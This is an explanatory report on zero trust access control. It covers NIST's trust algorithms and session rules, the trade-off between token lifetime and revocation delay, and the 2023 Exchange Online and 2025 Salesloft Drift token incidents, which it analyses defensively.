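The trust algorithm uses five kinds of information. The first is the request, which includes the resource Maria wants and details such as her laptop's operating system version. The second is a database of people and programs, which supplies her privileges and the results of her identity checks. The third is an inventory of devices, like the one Google built, which supplies the laptop's known condition for comparison with what the system observes. The fourth is the payroll database's minimum requirements, such as a second proof of identity. The fifth is threat reports, which cover malicious software in circulation or suspicious traffic from a device.

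Google's rules often admitted whole groups, such as engineers. Rose and colleagues wanted companies to assign privileges person by person rather than by role alone. This follows the principle of least privilege more closely, but it gives administrators many more permissions to keep up to date.

A criteria-based algorithm grants access to a resource only if the request meets every condition listed for that resource. If the payroll database requires a fully patched laptop and Maria's laptop is missing a patch, the policy engine denies her request.

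A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose identity is worth up to 50 points, the laptop's condition up to 30, and time and place up to 20, and the payroll database requires more than 70. Maria gets 50 for a strong login, 15 for the laptop with the missing patch, and 20 for working from home at her usual hours. Her total is 85, so she gets in. If the same login and laptop appeared at three in the morning in an unfamiliar place, the total would be 65. The engine could refuse the request or let her read the data but not change it.

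A score lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. This lets Maria keep working on the day a patch comes out, but it may also help an attacker who has stolen a valid login. A score is also harder to explain. Rose and colleagues note that the weights may be part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm, so the company may not be able to find out why the engine granted access.

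Algorithms also differ in whether they use a person's history. A "singular" algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster, while a "contextual" one compares it with what the person usually does. NIST's example is a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert. A singular one may not, because the clerk has permission to open each record. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the company's equipment allows them. A contextual algorithm would probably still miss an attacker who took 25 records a day.

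NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* predicts an initial tuning period with either kind of trust algorithm, during which the engine wrongly refuses people and administrators adjust the criteria or weights.

### Per request or per session?

Suppose Maria opens the payroll database in the morning and reads 30 records by evening. A system that authorizes each request would check her access for every record, while one that authorizes each session might check it only once, when she connects.

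*Zero Trust Architecture* specifies per-request decisions in its definition of zero trust, but its third tenet is that access is granted "on a per-session basis". Rose and colleagues add that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not directly before the session or transaction. So if Maria proves her identity at nine and opens the database at eleven, the system may rely on the nine o'clock check.

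Permission to use the payroll database does not give a user access to the sales database. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* also warns against treating all of a user's later requests as equally valid because that user has logged in once. A company that follows this guidance does better than one that relies on the perimeter model.

The two phrases are compatible if "request" means a request to open a session. The components fit that reading, since the engine decides before the channel opens and the data then flows separately. But the definition is then much weaker than complete mediation, because the system checks only the first access and reuses that decision for later accesses in the session.

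The sixth tenet describes constant reassessment of trust, with "possible reauthentication and reauthorization" during a session. The company's policy might call for a new check after a set time, when the person asks for a new resource or modifies one, or when the system detects unusual behaviour. The administrator can pause the session during the check and end it if the check fails. In a separate list of assumptions, Rose and colleagues say that evaluation of a device should continue throughout the session.

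Because the tenet calls only for "possible" rechecks, each company decides when to make them, and its policy may balance security against availability, ease of use and cost. One company might recheck every five minutes and another every twelve hours, and both could say they follow the tenet. If Maria moved to the sales department at noon, the first company's system would refuse her access to salaries by 12:05, while the second's might let her read them until midnight. Rose and colleagues set no maximum session length or revocation delay.

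The fifth requirement of 1975 is that a system must systematically update remembered decisions when authority changes. The NIST design makes such updates possible, because the policy administrator can shut down a connection when the policy engine reverses an earlier approval. It does not require a company to make these updates within any particular time.

BeyondCorp's web proxy was stricter than the third tenet because it applied its rules to every request. The proxy checked Google's remote desktop sessions only at the start, which is about as loose as the tenet allows. A general text probably has to allow both approaches.

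Another difficulty in the example of the clerk with 100 records is that the component counting the records has to observe each one the clerk opens, but does not have to approve it first. By the time the alert goes out, the clerk has already read the first hundred.

### What lies behind the enforcement point

In NIST's airport comparison, the boarding area is the implicit trust zone. A passenger with a ticket to Boston can walk up to any gate there, and only a second check at the gate keeps that passenger off the plane to Denver.

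Rose and colleagues describe four ways to arrange enforcement points, which leave different things unchecked.

The device agent and gateway model, used in Maria's example, can leave the smallest unchecked zone. The gateway stands directly in front of one resource, which communicates only with the gateway. The model mainly leaves activity inside the resource unchecked, such as which pay records Maria opens. Malware on her laptop might also be able to use the channel she opened. The model suits companies that manage their devices well and do not let staff use personal ones.

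In the enclave model, the gateway stands at the edge of a group of resources, such as a data center. This model is useful for old systems that cannot work with their own gateways. If the payroll database shares an enclave with a program that sends notifications to staff, an attacker who takes over that program can try to reach the database without passing another enforcement point. Rose and colleagues concede that the gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually, and that people may see resources they have no right to use. Because an enclave is a small perimeter, a company gains little by putting most of its servers in one.

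The resource portal model needs no special software on the user's device, so it works for contractors and for employees' own laptops. The portal is a single gateway in front of one resource or a whole enclave, so the size of the zone behind it varies. An additional weakness is that the portal can examine a device only when it connects, and may be unable to monitor it continuously for malicious software or missing patches. Attackers can also find the portal and try to break in or flood it with traffic.

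The application sandbox model is meant to protect applications on an infected device. Approved applications run in sealed compartments on the laptop, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program. If Maria installs an infected game, the payroll application may still be safe. But the company has to maintain these applications on every device and make sure each is secure, because the enforcement point accepts their requests. The compartments also don't shrink the zone on the server's side.

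Rose and colleagues want access rules to be as fine-grained as possible, but none of the four models checks access to each record. Application programmers have to add those checks, as they did at Google.

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST SP 800-207A, moves the enforcement point inside the application. It covers applications made of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another over the network and may run in several companies' clouds. One click by Maria could set off half a dozen of these calls. Chandramouli and Butcher argue that rules based on network addresses are not enough here and that companies should add rules based on the identities of the user and the calling service.

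A small proxy beside each microservice, called a sidecar, can enforce these rules without changing the microservice's code. In one example, a rule lets one service call another only to read data from the part labeled "/public". The proxy has to examine each call to apply such a rule, which is closer to complete mediation than approving a connection once. Even so, Chandramouli and Butcher repeat the phrase "on a per-session basis" when they describe how a system should grant access.

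### Threats to the design itself

Sending every access decision through one engine makes that engine an obvious target for attackers. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process as the first threat. An administrator who can edit the engine's rules might disrupt the whole company with an unapproved change or a mistake. An attacker who controls the policy administrator could open connections that the engine would have refused. The enforcement points would carry out the policy administrator's commands because they can't verify them independently. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring the engine and the policy administrator and logging every change to their configuration. These measures help investigators afterwards but may not stop the first bad connection.

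The second threat is denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms or cuts off a component so that nobody can use it. Resources cannot connect to one another without the policy administrator's permission, so losing that component could stop work across the company. An attacker might also block a single branch office's traffic. A cloud provider can also take the policy engine offline by accident. Running copies in several places reduces the risk but does not remove it.

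A company therefore has to choose what the enforcement points do when they cannot reach the engine. They can deny all requests, which stops work, or keep using the engine's earlier decisions, as Google's proxy did with its snapshots. Rose and colleagues leave this open and call for research on how a network behaves when a component is unreachable.

NIST also warns that an attacker with a personnel employee's login and company laptop may still be able to read the employee database, although moving on to anything else should be harder. Encryption limits what monitoring tools can inspect, so they may have to rely on details such as where the traffic is going. The records a company collects under the seventh tenet are worth stealing, and so are its access rules, because they show which accounts can open the most valuable data. A company may also become dependent on one vendor's data formats.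 Finally, an attacker might trick the software agents that help run the system into misusing their privileges.

Rose and colleagues wrote that building a zero trust network from scratch is rarely practical for an organisation that already has a network, and that most would run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security "for an indefinite period". A company would first need an inventory of its users, devices and processes, because a policy engine that lacks information will tend to refuse legitimate requests. It would then move one business process at a time, perhaps starting with a low-risk one, and have the new rules only report problems at first, before they blocked anything.

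Rose and colleagues thought that attackers on a mixed network might concentrate on the processes a company had not yet moved to zero trust and use them to get into the rest. They thought attackers might also put more effort into tricking people into giving up their second proof of identity.

### Nineteen trial systems

According to the vendor survey for the 2020 text, zero trust products were not mature enough for widespread adoption. NIST then invited technology companies to build working examples in its laboratory. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35). This voluntary guide, published in June 2025, covers 19 example systems, or "builds", made with 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cisco and Amazon's cloud division.

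The laboratory simulated four companies, a branch office and a coffee shop. A firewall still protected the edge of each company's network, so the builds were hybrids of the kind Rose and colleagues had predicted. The first three builds used mostly identity and device-management products that a company might already own, and protected only resources on its premises. The next three added resources in the cloud. The last thirteen used a wider range of methods, such as dividing a network into small guarded segments.

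Borchert and colleagues defined eight use cases with 57 scenarios. These include a thief using a stolen login, one program calling another, and an employee receiving temporary access that ends with the task. They ran some scenarios by hand and automated others. To see how the defenses responded, they also installed a tool that imitates attackers.

Seventeen scenarios concern changes in the confidence level a system assigns to a user or device, and most of them test the sixth tenet's requirements. In one, a user's laptop stops meeting the company's security rules during an open session, so the system should end the session. In another, a user who tries to open a forbidden resource should lose an existing session with a different one. Borchert and colleagues left this group out for the first three builds and two of the next three. All the scenarios were in scope for the last thirteen.

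The early builds had large gaps. Two of the first three rechecked users and their devices during a session but never checked the identity or condition of the machine that held the resource, so an employee with a healthy laptop could have connected to a compromised server. Neither of these builds could stop an unknown device from joining the network.

Many of the other problems came from products that did not work together. In one build, a Forescout tool could receive data from Microsoft's device manager showing that a laptop did not comply with the rules, but could not send its own findings back. If the Forescout tool found the problem first, Microsoft's login system might never receive that information and could keep letting the laptop sign in.

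The same thing happened on a larger scale when a company had several policy decision points, which Borchert and colleagues said is not unusual. These typically do not share information. One may have data showing that Maria's laptop is unsafe while another has data showing that her account is behaving strangely, but neither has both. The access rules are also spread among them, so administrators have trouble understanding the policy as a whole. This is a serious weakness for the fifth requirement of 1975, because a company that withdraws Maria's access at one decision point may have to withdraw it again at the others.

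Software-as-a-service applications add more decision points. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni pointed out that these applications have their own rules about who can access what, and that zero trust plans often leave them out. His company sells protection for these applications, so he has a commercial interest in the point, but it agrees with what the laboratory found.

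The project did not cover industrial control systems or the small connected devices known as the Internet of Things, and it did not set out to test whether zero trust reduces break-ins at real companies. Rose and colleagues had written in 2020 that somebody still needed to develop measures of success. The general findings of the 2025 guide are mostly about which functions worked and which products could exchange information. They give no figures for attacks stopped, running costs, the delay that the checks add to people's work, or how long any build took to revoke access. Borchert and colleagues wrote only that, in the two early builds that rechecked users, a session which fails its checks "will eventually be terminated".

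## What is lost when a token stands in for the check?

In most company systems, a session continues because the user's software holds an access token. Suppose Maria, a payroll clerk, logs in at 9:00 and receives a token that is valid until 10:00. Her browser sends it with each request, and the payroll application accepts it without checking the login system for changes. If the company moves Maria to sales at 9:10, she can keep reading salaries for fifty minutes.

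The token affects two of the 1975 requirements, updating remembered decisions and identifying the source of a request. It can be out of date, as Maria's is at 9:10, and someone other than Maria can have it.

### A ticket that travels

Saltzer and Schroeder described something very similar to a token, which they called a ticket. In a ticket-oriented system, each user holds a ticket for every object they may open, and a guard admits anyone with the right ticket. In a list-oriented system, the guard looks up each visitor on a list of authorized people. If the payroll file has a list, its owner can cross Maria off and the guard will turn her away on her next visit. If she holds a ticket, somebody has to take it back or get the guard to stop accepting it.

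Saltzer and Schroeder defined a ticket as "unforgeable" and wrote that a system could treat it as "incontestable proof" of the presenter's authority. On one computer, the operating system could stop programs from forging tickets. An access token crosses networks and may sit on many machines, so the login system instead protects it with a digital signature made with a secret key. Applications use a matching public key to confirm that the token came from the login system and that nobody has altered it. A token is very hard to forge while the secret key stays secret, but the signature doesn't stop people from copying it.

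*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft NIST guidance for federal agencies and their cloud providers, lists what a token should contain. The list includes a signature, the names of the issuer, the user and the application meant to accept the token, a unique identifier, the times of issue and of the last login, and the period in which the token is valid. An application that checks all this can be fairly sure that the login system approved this user at a particular time, but it cannot tell from the token whether the approval still stands or who sent the token.

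A stateless system relies only on the token's signed contents. In a stateful system, the login service keeps a record of every open session, and applications consult it. An administrator can then close Maria's session in one place, and her next request fails. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that people typically consider stateful systems more secure but have long thought them too slow for large, distributed systems. Stateful systems are also not usually practical when the login service and the application belong to different organisations. Many companies use both.

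### What the token saves

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, and each person's computer makes three requests a minute through an eight-hour day. To check every request against its current rules, the company would have to make 14.4 million decisions a day, or an average of 500 a second over those eight hours.

If each person instead holds a five-minute token, the login system makes one decision per person every five minutes, or 960,000 a day. With one-hour tokens, it makes only 80,000, so each decision covers 180 requests. These figures assume one token per person. Someone who uses four applications may need four tokens, and if everyone did, the totals would quadruple.

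Relying on a token instead of checking each request delays revocation. If a token lasts for time *T* and the company withdraws Maria's authority at a random moment in that period, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so the mean delay is *T*/2. That is 2.5 minutes for a five-minute token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. At her normal pace of three requests a minute, Maria could make about 90 more requests in those 30 minutes.

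A program could make far more requests, so the average understates the benefit of short tokens. Suppose a dismissed employee needs four minutes to copy the payroll database. If access is withdrawn at a random moment, a one-hour token will still work for at least four minutes in about 93% of cases, and a five-minute token in only 20%. Assuming a random moment may also understate the risk. If everyone logs in at nine and one-hour tokens renew on the hour, a manager who always withdraws access at five past will always leave 55 minutes of use.

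Short-lived tokens make a company more dependent on its login system. With one-hour tokens issued at random times, a ten-minute failure of that system will lock out about a sixth of the staff. With five-minute tokens, it will lock out everyone within five minutes.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended in December 2025 that access tokens generally last no more than one hour. They called this a preference that agencies could adjust, because systems' other protections differ so much that a single threshold is very hard to set. NIST also invited comments on the time limit. NIST's *News & Updates* lists the final version under September 15, 2026.

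This advice does not require people to log in every hour. Along with the access token, the login system can issue a refresh token, which the user's software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The login system can apply its current rules at each exchange. If Maria is no longer recorded as a payroll clerk, the system refuses the exchange, and her access ends when her current token expires. The provider can therefore stop her without making every access token revocable.

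The calculation of *T*/2 depends on this step. A login system that renewed tokens without checking Maria's current job would leave her with access for the whole life of the refresh token, which might be days. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise that a person's refresh token should last no longer than the time allowed between logins. Unattended programs are harder to handle because nobody is there to log in. They often have much longer access, and the system has to check other evidence, such as whether a request comes from a registered server.

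### Sending notice of a change

A company can also keep the one-hour token and tell applications when to stop accepting it. Suppose the login system sends a notice as soon as Maria's authority changes. The notice takes a time *d* to arrive and has a probability *p* of getting lost. If it arrives, the revocation delay is *d*. If it gets lost, the application accepts the token until it expires, after *T*/2 on average. The mean delay is therefore:

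(1 − *p*)*d* + *pT*/2

With a delivery time of one minute, a loss rate of 1% and a one-hour token, this gives 0.99 + 0.30, or about 1.3 minutes. (The formula very slightly overstates the delay, because a few tokens expire while the notice is on its way.)

| Method | Decisions a day | Mean revocation delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every request | 14,400,000 | Near zero | Depends on how current the rules are |
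| Five-minute tokens | 960,000 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One-hour tokens | 80,000 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One-hour tokens with notices | 80,000 | 1.3 minutes | 60 minutes |

On average, notices end access sooner than five-minute tokens do, with a twelfth as many decisions. They keep that advantage until more than about 5% of notices are lost. The longest delay is still an hour, which the average doesn't show. Out of every hundred people who lose their authority, one keeps access for half an hour on average.

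Lost notices may also be unevenly distributed. A network failure could stop every notice for an afternoon, and an attacker who knew that a notice was coming might try to block it. In both cases, the token's expiry still limits the delay. If a company trusted notices enough to extend its tokens to 24 hours, the mean delay would rise to about 8 minutes and the longest to a full day.

Microsoft implements this idea as continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or a user's password changes, the login system notifies services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The service then refuses the user's existing token even though it has not expired. The user's software must return to the login system, which applies the current rules before it issues a new token.

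This is easiest when one company runs both the login service and the software that relies on it. Maria's employer may use one firm's login service and another's payroll software, and the two need a common format for notices. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has published one called the Shared Signals Framework, which sets out how one organisation reports security events to another and how the receiver asks for events about particular users. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a session, a changed password or a laptop that no longer meets the company's rules. The trial systems in NIST's laboratory would probably have benefited from something like this.

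A notice under these specifications only informs the receiver, which decides how to respond. The payroll firm could receive word of Maria's transfer within a second and still leave her session open, so *d* in the formula has to include the time the receiver takes to act. Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly write that the value of shared signals depends on which signals partners send, how quickly they send them and how accurate they are.

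In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, urged cloud providers to adopt Shared Signals and found that some had not given enough priority to emerging standards of this kind. Late in 2025, NIST was still asking reviewers of its draft how mature and widely used the products were, so a given supplier may not support these standards.

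Even a provider that receives a notice may struggle to act on it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that one login often leads to many access tokens for different applications, and that revoking them all at once can be extremely complicated, or impossible in a stateless system. They ask login services at least to refuse to renew any token connected with a suspect login until the user logs in again. They also point to two draft internet standards for faster revocation. One lets applications fetch a list from the issuer showing which tokens it has cancelled. An application that fetches the list every ten minutes could still accept a cancelled token for up to ten minutes.

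### Asking every time

Modern computers can easily handle the 500 decisions a second in the example. Google makes permission decisions on a much larger scale with Zanzibar, a central service that applications such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube consult when somebody tries to open something. Zanzibar stores permissions as short statements, for example that Maria may view a certain folder. The application checks with Zanzibar whether the statement for that person and object is true, which is closer to a guard checking a list than to one accepting tickets.

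A central list does not remove the problem of old decisions. To answer quickly, Zanzibar keeps copies of its permissions in data centers around the world, and a copy may lag behind the latest change. Suppose Maria loses access to a folder at noon, and a minute later her former manager puts a list of next year's bonuses there. If a distant data center still has the permissions from 11:59, a check there could let Maria read the list.

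Google deals with this by recording the order of events. When the manager saves the list of bonuses, the application gets a marker, called a zookie, from Zanzibar and stores it with the document. The marker represents a time after the change at noon. When Maria tries to open the document, the application sends the marker with its request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that time, so it denies her access.

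If Maria loses access at noon, she could still briefly open a document that nobody has edited since the morning, because Zanzibar may check it against permissions from slightly before noon. She had been free to read that content all along. This guarantee is narrower than the 1975 text requires, since some remembered permissions stay in use after authority changes. But it protects new information from people who have already lost access, which is probably what matters most, and it lets Google answer most permission checks from a nearby copy.

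Zanzibar takes the user's name from the application that calls it. If an intruder is using Maria's login, Zanzibar will look up Maria's permissions correctly and without delay, and the intruder will be able to see whatever Maria is allowed to see.

### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, and an application cannot distinguish a copy from the original. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post about AI agents by two of the institute's security specialists, says that bearer tokens "do not prove identity". It adds that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that giving agents long-lived tokens repeats an old mistake.

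In 2021, hackers used a stolen authentication token to enter Microsoft's network. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had bought a company called Affirmed Networks and given one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes that the hackers had broken into the engineer's computer before the purchase. They captured the token and presented it again to log in as that engineer. They did not need the engineer's password or any second proof of identity, because the token recorded that the login had already succeeded.

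Proof-of-possession methods make a stolen copy of a token less useful. The one both the Board and NIST recommend is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Maria's software creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and proves it holds the secret one. The login system then puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token before signing it.

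From then on, the token is not enough by itself. With each request, Maria's software also sends a short statement of the address it wants and the time, signed with the secret key. The payroll application checks that the signature matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot sign a new statement without the secret key. Even a thief who also copies an old statement can do little with it, because it applies to only one address and soon expires.

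Amazon's cloud division doesn't use bearer tokens for much of its access. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it gives customers separate keys for each user or role. The customer's software derives a signing key from these and signs every request with it, so that each signature authorizes only the action requested. Someone who intercepted a request could repeat it but not change it.

These methods are only as secure as the secret key. If malicious software controls Maria's laptop, it may be able to copy the key or make the laptop sign anything. A newer method called device-bound session credentials keeps the key in a protected part of the laptop's hardware so that nobody can copy it to another machine, but malicious software on the laptop can still use it. Google ran into the same limit with BeyondCorp.

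Proof of possession also does nothing about Maria's transfer to sales. She still has her laptop and her key, and her signature is as valid at 9:11 as it was at 9:00. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that agencies can use device-bound credentials to justify longer sessions or longer-lived tokens. This makes sense if theft is the main worry, because a stolen token is much less useful without the device's key. But the extra time also goes to people whose authority the company has withdrawn. An agency that extends its tokens from one hour to eight raises the mean revocation delay for its staff from 30 minutes to four hours, unless it also sends notices.

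### The Drift tokens

Two large intrusions, one in 2023 and one in 2025, involved tokens that the receiving systems accepted as valid. The tokens used in 2025 were genuine but stolen. They belonged to Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had on their websites. The sales software firm Salesloft operated Drift, and customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. The tokens let Drift fetch data from Salesforce without a person logging in each time.

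Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the misuse of the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruders exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts without needing a flaw in Salesforce's own software. They then searched the data for passwords and other credentials that might open further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

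On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for the connection. That day Salesloft also announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect the two services, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the notice did not mention theft. The damage was wider than Salesloft first thought. Larsen and colleagues reported on August 28 that the intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, on August 9, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens after it found out, nearly three weeks after the intruders had used them.

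Of the requirements, reliable identification of the source failed most clearly. Drift was entitled to the data, and Salesforce accepted anyone who held Drift's tokens as Drift. Checking every request against Drift's current permissions would not have helped before August 20, because nobody had withdrawn those permissions.

For the same reason, revocation delay accounts for only the last part of this case. That delay is measured from when a company withdraws authority, and the intruders had at least twelve days before anybody did so. Shorter-lived access tokens would probably have made little difference, because the intruders had also stolen refresh tokens and could have used them to get new access tokens.

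A different kind of check on each request might have worked. If Drift had needed a secret key to use its tokens, and Salesloft had stored that key somewhere the intruders did not reach, the stolen tokens would have been useless to them. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's registered servers could also have helped Salesforce customers. A few months later, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended device registration and detection of suspicious use for any refresh token that a program holds, with proof of possession where possible. A contextual trust algorithm, the kind Rose and colleagues preferred, might have detected that a chat tool was suddenly exporting whole collections of records, though perhaps only after the first few collections had been exported.

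### The forged Exchange Online tokens

In May and June 2023, intruders used forged tokens to read email in the Microsoft Exchange Online accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Investigators believe the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, is affiliated with the Chinese government. The same group had entered Microsoft's network in 2021 with the engineer's token, and Google has linked it to Operation Aurora, the attack that came before BeyondCorp.

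The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Tokens signed with it should have worked only for consumer email. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys through one service without adequately updating its token-checking software to tell them apart. Exchange Online therefore also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for business and government mailboxes, which gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

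The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. In June, it was warned by an alert it had written itself, based on a log of which mail items users opened. The department could see that log only because it paid for a more expensive license. Microsoft first assumed that somebody had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and it took ten days to establish that the tokens had not come from its login system. The log did not prevent the theft of the emails, but without it the intruders might have continued for much longer.

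Reliable identification of the source failed here too, in a more basic way than in the Drift case. Salesforce had received tokens issued by a legitimate system, whereas Exchange Online accepted forged tokens and the user information in them. An intruder with the signing key could write any name and expiry time into a token, so shorter lifetimes would have been no obstacle. A permission check on every email would not have stopped the intruders either, because checking a forged token that named Gina Raimondo would only confirm that Raimondo may read her own mail.

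A stateful check would probably have stopped the forged tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers record each token when they issue it and look it up in that record when somebody presents it. A forged token has no entry, even if its signature is valid. Google told the Board that it had redesigned its identity system after Aurora to use stateful tokens as much as possible. The Board acknowledged that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system, so some tokens will still be checked by signature alone.

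DPoP would have been a weak defense in this case, because someone who can sign tokens can put the fingerprint of their own key into them and then prove possession of that key. The Board still recommended bound tokens, partly because some victims and investigators had spent a lot of time checking whether the intruders had replayed stolen tokens, which binding would have ruled out. It also recommended separate signing keys for separate customers, so that one stolen key could not give access to every customer's accounts.

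The key was a stored decision that nobody had updated. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed the removal. The company changed its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. The responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Microsoft finally made the key invalid in June 2023, about 27 months late, and also had to clear related data that other systems had stored. As of March 2024, it still did not know how the intruders had got the key.

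The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing its keys by hand or had finished automating the process. It suggested frequent automatic changes, for instance every month. Galluzzo and Regenscheid later proposed that a signing key last at most 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, three months if it serves a single customer, and a year if it belongs to an agency's own system. They also wanted providers to accept both the old and new keys briefly during each change, so that people would not be locked out.

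## How much access is checked in practice, and does it reduce breaches?

A token at least records that a check took place, but much of the access in an ordinary company probably never goes through an enforcement point, because most zero trust projects cover only part of the company's systems. The ideal measure would be the share of individual accesses that are checked. Surveys measure coverage much more loosely, by asking security managers whether they have a zero trust strategy and roughly how much it covers.

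### What the surveys count

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) announced that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partially implemented a zero trust strategy. It based this figure on a survey of 303 security leaders in the last quarter of 2023. All of them worked for organisations that had implemented such a strategy or were planning to, so the sample excluded organisations with no interest in zero trust.

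Gartner did not state whether the 63% is a share of those 303 people or of some larger group it questioned first. If it is a share of the 303, about 191 organisations had started and the other 112 had only plans. In that case, the figure can't describe organisations worldwide. The announcement also leaves out the wording of the question. The category "fully or partially" could include both Google and a company with one application behind a proxy.

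According to Gartner, a typical zero trust strategy covers half or less of an organisation's environment. In its survey, 16% of respondents expected theirs to cover three quarters or more, and 11% expected less than a tenth. John Watts, a Gartner analyst, said that for most organisations zero trust mitigates a quarter or less of the total risk.

If we take these figures at face value, and 63 of 100 equally sized companies each have a strategy that covers half the company, zero trust covers about 32% of their combined environment. The share of accesses checked may differ, because "environment" might mean computers, applications or people, and a covered system may check a payroll clerk once in the morning and then let her read salaries all day.

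People also drop the qualifications from survey figures when they repeat them. *Zero Trust Architecture: A Systematic Literature Review* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025) cites a Gartner survey as showing that more than half of companies worldwide have partly or fully implemented zero trust. It also cites a forecast that the market will grow from $31.63 billion in 2023 to $133 billion by 2032, or about 17% a year. Spending is a poor measure of how much access is checked, since a company can buy an access proxy and send very little traffic through it.

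A product's "zero trust" label is also unreliable. In *Zero Trust in the Context of IoT*, Bobelin (2023) reviewed industry publications on bringing small connected devices, such as sensors and cameras, into zero trust systems. Many vendors and researchers, the review found, used the label with little or no compliance with the model.

### What the US government asked of its agencies

In January 2022, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-09, which set more specific zero trust goals for federal agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. Agencies had to adopt phishing-resistant login methods, keep a complete inventory of their devices, and encrypt their internal web traffic. Each also had to make at least one internal system safely usable over the public internet without a VPN, much as Google had done with its own applications.

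The memorandum requires an agency's system to consider at least one fact about the device, as well as the person's identity, when deciding whether to admit someone. This is a real advance on a password alone. But an agency could probably comply by examining a laptop once, when a session opens, so the requirement is much weaker than a check on every access.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, publishes a maturity model for grading progress toward zero trust. The second version, from April 2023, covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data. It grades an agency separately in each area as traditional, initial, advanced or optimal, so an agency could be advanced on identity but still traditional on data.

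The model's stages differ widely in how agencies grant access. At the traditional stage, an agency grants permanent access and reviews it periodically. At the initial stage, access expires. At the advanced stage, the agency grants access for a session and according to need, and at the optimal stage it automatically grants just enough access for an individual action. Only the optimal stage comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle. An agency with short, well-chosen sessions would rank as advanced, but to satisfy the principle it would still need to handle changes of authority during a session.

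The Defense Department's ambition is closer to theirs. It describes "continual verification of each user, device, application, and transaction" in a passage that Gambo and Almulhem quote. Its November 2022 strategy divided the work into 152 activities. The 91 that make up the target level are due by the end of September 2027, less than ten months away as of December 2026.

A count of completed activities is easy to report, but it treats all activities as equally important. An office could finish 90 of the 91 and leave open the one route an attacker needs. The civilian goals have a similar weakness, because they list the functions an agency should have, and an agency can have all of them while a large share of its traffic bypasses them.

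### Accesses that escape the check

Some of that traffic stays behind the gateway, in the implicit trust zone. If a hospital puts one gateway in front of forty heart monitors, malicious software in one monitor can try to connect to the other thirty-nine without being checked. Bobelin describes the same weakness in networks that companies divide into segments. Both cases fall short of coverage, the first of the 1975 requirements.

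Older equipment often cannot take part in access checks. Engineers call a device "brownfield" if it came with old software and they can add little or nothing to it. A factory's ten-year-old temperature sensor, for example, may be unable to store a certificate or run a program that reports on its condition. The factory can isolate the sensor, scan it from outside, or put a gateway beside it to handle the checks on its behalf. Bobelin notes that scanning from outside gives less control than running software on the device.

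The gateway solution breaks one of the zero trust guidelines that Bobelin lists, which is that the two ends of a connection must do the authentication and encryption themselves. The factory's application can verify only that the gateway sent a reading. A laptop plugged into the last few meters of cable, between the sensor and the gateway, might pass for the sensor, and the gateway would forward its readings as the sensor's. That may be an acceptable risk for a temperature reading, though less so if the reading controls a furnace.

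Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, create a different kind of gap. Maria's employer might have one for a program that runs at two in the morning and sends the month's salaries to the bank. The company's strictest rule requires a second proof of identity for anything to do with payroll. Nobody is awake to provide it when the program runs, so an administrator gives the account a standing exemption, even though this program moves more money than any other at the company.

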